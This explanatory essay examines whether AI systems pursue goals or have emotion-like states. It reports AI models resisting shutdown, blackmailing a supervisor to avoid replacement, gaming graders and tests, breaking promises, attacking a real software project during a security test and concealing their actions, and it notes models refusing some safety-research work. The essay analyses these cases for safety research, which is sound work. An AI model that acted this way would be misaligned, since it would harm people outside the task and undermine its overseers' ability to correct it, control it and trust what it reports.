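A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers still more possibilities, and no computer could check them all. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of working out what is relevant without first examining everything that might be relevant. Heylighen thinks that living things solve it with their values, which direct their attention to what matters. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks a machine whose intelligence was separate from its values would get lost among the possibilities.

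Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence for the same reason. A machine that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and every living person. It would also have to work out how its solutions affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites, but the metal can rust. He concludes that nothing, however intelligent, could finish this task.

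His arithmetic does rule out a machine that considers everything. But chess is an awkward example for him, because chess engines face this huge number of sequences, pursue only the goal of winning, and beat every human. They look at a limited number of promising moves and use a value function to choose among them, so they have values in a sense, but not moral ones. The frame problem therefore shows that an intelligent system needs a good sense of what matters for its goal, but not that the goal has to be one we would approve of.

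Heylighen could reply that such shortcuts work only in narrow fields. He points out that they usually depend on special knowledge of the problem, and that language models became flexible by learning from human writing, which is full of human values. But understanding what people care about is not the same as caring about it, as Dung argued about superintelligence.

The argument about obstacles also overstates how much an AI would have to foresee. Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't need a complete list of threats to its task. It only has to notice a person reaching for its off switch. Heylighen's own examples of the human drive for power include Roman emperors, medieval kings and modern dictators. None of them could have foreseen every obstacle, yet they pursued power anyway, despite their rich and conflicting human values.

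### Does a model trained on human text take on human values?

Heylighen thinks that language models are ethical by default, because they learn from authors who mostly write what readers will find acceptable. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". If a user asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, Heylighen says it will suggest machinery and materials, with zero chance that it will suggest human flesh.

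This seems plausible for ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o's refusal to cure cancer by giving people tumours fits it well. But human writing also includes crime novels, accounts of massacres and advice on fraud, and a different context can make a very different continuation probable. How a model completes a sentence about murder is also weak evidence of what an agent will do after many hours on a difficult task.

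Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. Heylighen warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage *reward hacking*, in which the model exploits loopholes, as when the boat circled for points. He treats such training as something only a misguided company would do. But developers routinely use a milder version when they reward agents for completing tasks. Salib and Goldstein suggested that this could make a model's goals less human.

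Heylighen's view also contains a tension. Human values include wanting to stay alive, and often wanting money and power. If a model absorbs our sense of fairness from what we write, it could absorb these too. Heylighen would answer that an AI has only "acquired preferences", without a bodily drive behind them. Yet he relies on those same preferences to stop the paperclip designer from using human flesh. If they are strong enough to do that, they may also be strong enough to make a model resist being switched off.

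Heylighen thinks AI could still become unsafe if agents could copy themselves and the copies that spread best survived, whether or not they were useful to us. He thinks such agents could evolve values that conflict with ours and start competing with us for electricity.

### What evidence would settle the argument?

Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorems about power-seeking, criticises the 2019 exchange in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He complains that nobody realised they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for an AI, or that an AI will learn to seek it. Experiments can help to estimate the second probability.

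A useful experiment would give agents long tasks and a chance to avoid shutdown or gain extra access, without telling them to protect themselves. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if agents from many developers didn't take these opportunities, even as they became more capable and received more reinforcement learning. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence if the agents suspected a test. If agents trained only for ordinary work resisted shutdown, and did so more often as they improved, that would show that resisting shutdown doesn't require an evolved instinct.

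It would still be unclear whether the agents were calculating that survival helped with the task or imitating the human will to live. LeCun's first reply to Russell suggests checking whether an agent keeps resisting after it finishes the job. An agent that protects itself only to complete its task should stop, whereas one that has picked up a human attitude to death might continue. Developers would need to know which, because changing the agent's task could end the first kind of resistance but probably not the second.

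Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument would be weaker if models became more self-protective from one generation to the next while their developers were trying to select against it. For AI that might go feral, Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators should have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become able to evolve. A regulator could check, for instance, whether agents can copy themselves, whether the copies differ in ways they pass on, and whether the fastest-spreading versions survive without anyone's approval.

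None of these experiments could refute Searle, because a machine without beliefs or desires could produce any of the results.

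## Do current AI systems act as if they wanted something?

Researchers have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour, as Dennett's chess player does, because nobody can open up the model and find a list of them. They ask it to choose between outcomes, or give it a task and then put something in its way. Since 2025, models in such tests have threatened blackmail, dodged shutdown and broken promises. It is mostly clear from the records what the models did, but much harder to establish why.

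### What would count as evidence of a goal

A single act is weak evidence of a goal. Someone who opens a chemistry book may love chemistry or have an exam to pass. We could be more confident that a model has a goal if it behaved the same way across situations, for example by protecting itself both in an office and during a maths test. The model should also keep pursuing the goal when it meets an obstacle, as a travel agent does by finding a train when the flight has sold out. Finally, its trade-offs should be consistent. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no ranking of drinks can explain what they order.

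Even stable and persistent behaviour need not come from a goal of the model's own, meaning one that it brings to every task regardless of its instructions. It may come from zeal for the task that somebody assigned. The model may be imitating stories about AI, since it learned from a great deal of text in which threatened machines fight back. Or training may have rewarded similar behaviour. These explanations can overlap, but they make different predictions:

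| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A goal of the model's own | Very little, since it should appear in unrelated tasks and survive clear instructions |
| Zeal for the assigned task | Finishing the task, or a clear order that something else comes first |
| Imitation of stories about AI | Making the situation less like a story |
| Reward learned in training | Changing what the model believes will earn reward |

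### Do a model's preferences fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' trade-offs are consistent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

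A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a circular preference, like the one about drinks, in a quarter of all sets of three events. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to summarise each model's answers by giving every event a value. In their formula, the chance that a model prefers event *x* to event *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

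Here μ is the average value the model puts on an event, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot's average value is 1 higher than that of property rights and both have a σ of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot about 92 per cent of the time. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models than for smaller ones.

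The values also predicted some answers in the models' own words. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good result, as we'd expect if they treated some things as means to others. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

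Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The larger models' answers mostly opposed gaining power by force, but they favored accepting changes to the models' values less than smaller models' answers did. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show current models actively resist such changes.

The answers depend partly on how the question is asked. GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if a user asks outright. Swapping options A and B can also change an answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. This is sensible, but it can make a model's preferences look more settled than they are. Suppose a model picks the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it is option A and 50 per cent when it is option B. The combined figure of 70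 per cent looks like a mild preference but hides the large effect of option order.

Imitation could explain much of the consistency that remains. Larger models had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. A model that has learned what people commonly say about parrots and property could rank 500 events sensibly without being inclined to act on them. Choosing "A" also had no consequences for the models. Tests in which a model can act provide better evidence of whether it has a goal.

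### The blackmail scenario

In 2025 Anthropic put its Claude models in charge of email at a fictional company. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Claude worked out from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the first published results, from May 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the scenario made clear that its replacement would have similar values (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*).

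Commitment to a task is an obvious explanation for the blackmail, since a model can't finish its work once it is replaced. Anthropic tested this with a version in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. In their reasoning, some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others wrote that they doubted the description of the new model, or simply that self-preservation mattered. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion that the scenario was a set-up.

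The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret, a deadline and a villain. Readers of a thriller would expect the affair to matter to the plot, so the model may have been following the conventions of the story. Claude Opus 4's behaviour in other tests gives this explanation some support. When a scenario led it to believe that it had escaped from Anthropic's servers, it made backups of itself. When it found signs of fraud in a fictional drug company's clinical trials, it wrote to regulators and a newsroom without being told to. A survival goal fits the backups but not the letters, which did nothing to help the model survive. A tendency to act out the drama in a scenario fits both.

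Even if the model were imitating a story, its behaviour could still do harm, because a real manager could receive the same threat. Imitation would also make the behaviour harder to predict, since a model that follows the plot will act differently when the plot changes. The plot is not the only influence, because researchers have also changed how often a model resorts to blackmail by strengthening emotion-like patterns inside it. The 84 per cent figure therefore measures how Claude Opus 4 behaved in one carefully built situation, and is much weaker evidence of what it would do in an ordinary office.

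### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much less dramatic scenario. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway, for instance by disabling the program.

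The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent, but one that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 per cent.

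Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions explained most of this. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and then, in effect, to stop solving them, without saying which request came first. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | How often Gemini went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
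| Instructions ask the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown first and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as a failure even if Gemini only saved its work before shutting down, so the 7 per cent in the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. With the clearest instructions, o3 and the smaller, related model o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 runs of each version.

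Eagerness to complete the task fits these results best. In the last row, which is close to the check that LeCun's reply to Russell suggested, Gemini did not protect itself once its work was done. It also accepted being wiped when told that this took priority over the maths, which is hard to explain if it valued survival for its own sake. Its reasoning suggests that it sometimes treated the test as a puzzle. In a third of the runs where it had no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

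But a model that dodges shutdown to finish some maths is doing what Russell said a coffee robot would do. Critics of the DeepMind analysis argue that blaming "ambiguity" misses this. They think the models worked out that staying on would help with the task, and that clear instructions only outweighed that reasoning. It could reappear in any task where somebody forgot to give such instructions. The DeepMind side answers that it matters a great deal whether the goal comes from the instructions, because users who can set a model's goal in plain English can also set limits on it. They worry much more about a model with a long-term goal that it carries from one conversation to the next.

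Both sides have a point, and which is more convincing depends on how reliably models obey the limits. Grok 4 ignored a fairly clear instruction two-thirds of the time. Thorstad thinks that one unusual model is a poor basis for general conclusions, and reads most of the results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. He also points out that a model that kept doing maths would have harmed nobody. A model might be more willing to stop if it knew that carrying on would be catastrophic, but this test doesn't measure that.

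### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's output. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The researchers chose this method over simply telling the model what the grader rewarded because a capable model may recognise that as a test.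 In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. Højmark and colleagues ran this on an early and a late version of o3, both saved during a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They measured how often each one broke its promise:

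| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the invented documents, so those documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty stopped it. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

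A desire to finish the task can't explain this. A model that cared only about finishing would have broken its promise whatever the grader wanted, but the late version mostly kept it when it believed the grader preferred honesty. Imitation of stories about machines doesn't explain it well either. The researchers also tested beliefs about trivial matters of style that few stories cover, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little.

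If the later versions had simply been better at absorbing the invented documents, the effects of all the beliefs would probably have grown, not mainly those of beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues checked this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still appeared to lean towards the grader in three of four tests. The rise was weaker in some programming tests than in others, and OpenAI's public release of o3 had been through safety training that these versions lacked.

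Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Outside researchers trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit loopholes, and its average shift towards the grader on one point of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues collect signs of the same thing in newer models. The evaluation group METR recorded a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes in which neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned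 less reward, so the pattern was helping to produce the behaviour.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, behaved similarly when the security company Irregular tested it. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the testers prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking. That is plausible, since training usually rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, but the model may also have had trouble telling remembered code from code it had worked out.

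### The July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. This happened in ten of the 122 runs of a single cyber security challenge, which the institute ran with several models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

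In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attack did not succeed.

The design of the test made this more likely. The testers deliberately gave the models internet access, switched off the safeguards against hacking and set no rule against using the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Cyber Daily reports that they also set up the challenge incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more creative and less acceptable methods. The institute said its choices had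 enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record, but it had not expected behaviour this severe.

It was also unclear at first whether the agents knew that their targets were real. Anthropic had already found four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic explains that the instructions in those tests had wrongly told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that attacks a real target because it thinks the target is simulated is dangerous, but it isn't necessarily willing to hurt anyone.

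The follow-up investigations in October make that excuse less convincing for Mythos 5. Kumari reports that the institute replayed the situation and repeatedly gave the model information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm but continued anyway. Its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, a belief that would help justify attacking them to finish its task.

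Anthropic also replayed the incident from a point partway through the record. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent is not the rate to expect in a fresh test, because models can behave much worse when they continue from a bad start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. That model did not sabotage research spontaneously, but when the record showed sabotage already under way, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors and frequently tried to disguise what it was doing.

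A tendency to continue whatever is in the record might explain some of Mythos 5's behaviour, but the three other models mostly declined to attack from the same starting point. The difference probably came from how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The best explanation seems to be a strong drive to complete the assigned task, perhaps reinforced by rewards for finishing tasks, since the attack was a way to get the information the testers had asked for. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to preserve itself or gain power for later use.

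Such behaviour is not typical of every model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do some of the work. Refusing openly is much less worrying than pretending to help, because the researcher can see the refusal and give the job to somebody else.

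### Whose goals are they?

Current agents have goals in the weak sense. Mythos 5 tried one route to the protected information, found it blocked and tried another, and "it wanted the information" predicts this better than any description of its circuits could. As Boudry observes, a language model still sits idle until somebody asks it something, but once somebody did, a badly designed challenge was enough to make an agent act against a stranger.

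There is much less evidence that models value their own survival as a final goal. The best evidence for it is blackmail without an assigned goal, and the best evidence against it is Gemini's willingness to be wiped. A final goal should show up in both tests, even though the situations are very different. If a survival goal appears in a dramatic blackmail scenario but not in a maths test, it is either weak or partly a product of the scenario.

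Seeking the grader's approval is more plausibly one of the model's own goals. It appeared across many tasks, overrode what the model believed its developers wanted, and grew during training without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues explain why this goal is still risky, though it sounds safer than a will to survive. A model that wants approval will behave well if graders reward good behaviour, but when no grader is present it has no particular reason to do what its developers intended, and if the grader can be fooled, it will aim for what looks right. The researchers also can't tell from their method whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model that seeks approval only as a means would stop cooperating once the grader could no longer affect it.

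These results don't show whether the models feel anything. The researchers counted answers, threats, broken promises and attacks, and a system that felt dread at being replaced could produce the same counts as one that felt nothing. Models' statements about themselves are weak evidence because the models learned to write about shutdown from people who are afraid of dying. Calm behaviour is no better as evidence. Gemini didn't resist shutdown in any of 1,000 trials when its instructions were clear, but a system that felt fear could also follow clear instructions, as a frightened soldier can.

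## Do emotion-like states change how AI systems behave, and would care make them safer?

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has functional emotions, but researchers can look for emotion-like patterns inside the model and then change them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did both with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

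### Finding the patterns

As a language model reads, it turns each word fragment into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues studied how these numbers differ when the text involves a particular emotion. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of about 205,000 stories.

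They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, starting at the 50th fragment of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they took an average and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

v(desperate) = average activity in desperate stories − average activity across all emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories about people. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each emotion.

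Suppose a model's activity were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) in desperate stories and (3, 2) across all emotions. The vector for desperation is the difference, (2, 0). *Steering* means adding or subtracting some amount of this vector while the model is working. If the model's activity is (1, 4), adding half the vector changes it to (2, 4), and subtracting half changes it to (0, 4). The prompt stays the same, so a consistent change in behaviour must come from the steering.

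A vector made this way might only detect emotional words, so the researchers gave Claude messages in which a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, so the patterns respond to what a message means. They also distinguish Claude from the user, since activity just before Claude's reply predicted the emotional tone of that reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

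The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions. The researchers found no persistent activity that corresponds to an emotional state, though the model may be able to keep track of one by looking back at earlier text.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, explains why a text predictor would have such patterns. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger will predict the message better. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, but they can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

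### From preferences to blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They summarised its choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" pattern tended to be more active for activities that Claude preferred, and the "hostile" pattern tended to be more active for those it rejected.

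The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that scores *d* points more than its rival is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If Claude had no preference between two activities, steering one of them with "blissful" would make Claude choose it about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for "hostile".

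The blackmail scenario is a better test of whether the patterns affect what Claude does, because choosing an activity had no consequences for it. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs, though Anthropic says the released version rarely does. The "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

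Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm raised its blackmail rate to 72 per cent, while steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0.

Moderately strengthening the "anger" pattern increased blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail, as though nervousness had been holding the model back.

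The researchers found similar effects on cheating. They gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as summing lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern rose after each failed attempt, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut had passed.

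Steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it. When the researchers weakened "calm", Claude cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but sometimes the written reasoning remained composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation. Anthropic therefore suggests monitoring the internal patterns, and warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide what is going on inside.

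### The same idea in another model

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with a method they call E-STEER. They used three scales from psychology instead of emotion words. The scales are *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is), *arousal* (how intense it is) and *dominance* (how much in control someone feels). They looked for internal features that changed when they altered only the emotional label in a prompt. They then set each scale between −10 and 10, with 0 as neutral.

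For safety, they measured how often the model produced harmful, biased or made-up answers when users tried to provoke them. They also tested the model as an agent on tasks with several steps. All the changes in this table are relative to the neutral setting:

| Scale | Safer setting | Fall in unsafe answers | Best setting for agent tasks | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 53% | −3 | 16% |
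| Arousal | −3 | 22% | +3 | 17% |
| Dominance | +6 | 68% | +3 | 28% |

Lower arousal made the model safer, which fits the effect of "calm" on Claude. But the agent did best with higher arousal, so a developer who adjusted arousal only to help the agent complete more tasks might make the model less safe. The large improvement in safety from dominance came partly from the model often giving generic refusals at that setting, which are safe but not very useful.

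When Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen features instead of the emotional ones, performance on a set of logic problems varied about 71 per cent less. This suggests that the emotional features matter to performance, but it can't show that they represent emotion rather than something that usually accompanies it.

### Emotions or situations?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's patterns deserve the name "functional emotions". They argue that emotions serve both to interpret a situation, for example as a threat, and to reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act.

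They accept that Claude does something like the first job. But they point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, so a consistent pattern for fear looks to them more like a concept of fear than fear itself. They find less evidence of the second job, because the model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each fragment whether or not "afraid" is active.

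The point about brain imaging seems weak, since a machine could do the same job as a brain in a tidier way. Goldenberg and Gross say that an emotion need not take any particular physical form, and that even a crowd can have one. Their point about reorganisation is stronger, though a rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent is a large change in how the model tends to act, which is part of what they expect an emotion to produce. The patterns count as functional emotions if they only need to shape behaviour much as an emotion would, but they may not if an emotion must also change attention and speed.

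Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the patterns may represent situations, such as being under pressure with few options left, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for "desperate" would overlap with one for "few options left". Adding one vector also adds some of the other, in proportion to their *cosine similarity*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way. If the similarity were 0.6, for example, adding 10 units of "desperate" would also add 6 units of "few options left". Adding "desperate" could therefore increase blackmail even if desperation did not cause it.

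Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, strengthening positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while strengthening negative ones made it pause to reason. Sun and colleagues also found that a mildly negative state made Qwen safer. But desperation, which is also negative, rose before Mythos Preview cheated. Strengthening "perfectionist" restrained the model much as "paranoia" did, although perfectionism is a personality trait, not an emotion. Peiris thinks all of these results occur because the model does whatever suits the situation it represents.

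These findings also fit human emotions fairly well, since people can become reckless when confident and cheat when desperate. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that the emotional explanation becomes hard to refute if different emotions can have such different effects.

The test Peiris proposes could do more to settle the question. Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing in two episodes. In one, it got round a limit on its permissions with code that then erased itself. In the other, it overstated the uncertainty in an answer so that it would not look suspiciously accurate. Anthropic studied these episodes with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but did not report what the emotion patterns were doing.

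Peiris suggests measuring emotion patterns and concealment features in the same episodes. If the emotion patterns stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion patterns are missing what matters most for safety. If the two change together, the emotional explanation holds up. Researchers could also check whether features linked to cheating become active before desperation rises. If they do, desperation is probably a symptom of the situation and not the cause of the cheating. A monitor that tracks desperation could miss a model that conceals its actions without a rise in desperation.

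### Raising a risk without being necessary for it

Even if the patterns do represent emotions, it doesn't follow that AI needs functional emotions to be dangerous. Alcohol makes car crashes more likely, but sober drivers crash too. A state raises a risk if:

P(harm with the state) > P(harm without the state)

The state is necessary only if P(harm without the state) = 0.

The blackmail rate fell to 0 when researchers steered the model towards calm, but the added calm may itself restrain the model, so this result does not show how a model without emotion would behave. Neither does the original rate of 22 per cent, because the "desperate" pattern was already active before steering. A proper test would remove all the emotion patterns and count how often the model still resorted to blackmail.

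Even if the model then stopped completely, this would show only that one model needed the patterns in one scenario. Another system could reach the same decision by calculation. Russell's coffee robot, for example, presses its button because 1 is more than 1 − *p*, which is true whether or not the robot is desperate.

The model became more dangerous when it had less of an emotion-like state resembling nervousness. This raises the possibility that a machine without emotions would be a greater threat than one with them.

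### Would a machine without feeling be a sociopath?

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued for years that it would. Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, starts with the fact that the brain controls the body using a simplified model of it, which lets you know where your arm is with your eyes closed. He proposes that the brain has a similar model of its own attention. Because this model leaves out the neurons, it represents attention as a non-physical awareness of things. A robot with such a model would say and believe that it was aware of an apple in its hand.

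According to Graziano, people use the same machinery to understand each other. For example, we can't predict whether Frank will sit on a chair without some idea of whether he is aware of it. Graziano calls this ability the root of empathy and writes that without it "our computers are sociopaths". In a 2023 essay quoted by Futurism, he warned that a sociopathic machine would be "powerfully dangerous" if it could make important decisions. According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he still thinks conscious AI is the safer option, but he believes current language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls functions like heart rate.

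Graziano wants engineers to give a machine an internal model of attention that it can apply to itself and to others. A machine might have this capability without feeling anything. He says his theory explains why a machine would claim to have experiences, not how it could have them.

Graziano's comparison with human sociopaths also shows that consciousness isn't enough. He accepts that sociopaths are conscious and may know intellectually that other people have minds, but he thinks they lack an automatic sense of those minds, so other people seem like objects to them. A conscious machine could have the same defect.

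VanRullen considers a more modest version of the idea. He defines empathy as sharing another being's feelings as well as understanding them, so it requires consciousness. A conscious AI might therefore be more reluctant to cause us pain. At least two companies say they are promoting artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk, but VanRullen claims only that this could work. Empathy towards humans might also require something like a human body, and a conscious AI could turn against us because we had mistreated it. He adds that existential threats such as nuclear weapons have so far come mainly from humans, who are conscious and supposedly capable of empathy.

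### Maternal instincts and guardrails

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care about us as a mother cares about her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports a Las Vegas talk in which Hinton said any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He didn't think people could keep such systems submissive. He proposed building maternal instincts into AI, saying that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

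Hinton also argued that most AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want us to die. Dung applied the same reasoning to paperclips, arguing that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. If this is right, a machine that cared about us properly would keep doing so. But a machine with a slightly wrong kind of care would protect that care just as firmly, so developers might have to get the goal right the first time.

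According to VanRullen, Hinton believes that today's language models are already conscious and are nonetheless bringing an existential risk closer. On this view, the missing instinct would have to come from something other than consciousness, such as training.

Yann LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within hard-wired guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not swinging a robot arm near people while it holds a kitchen knife. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says such a system could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

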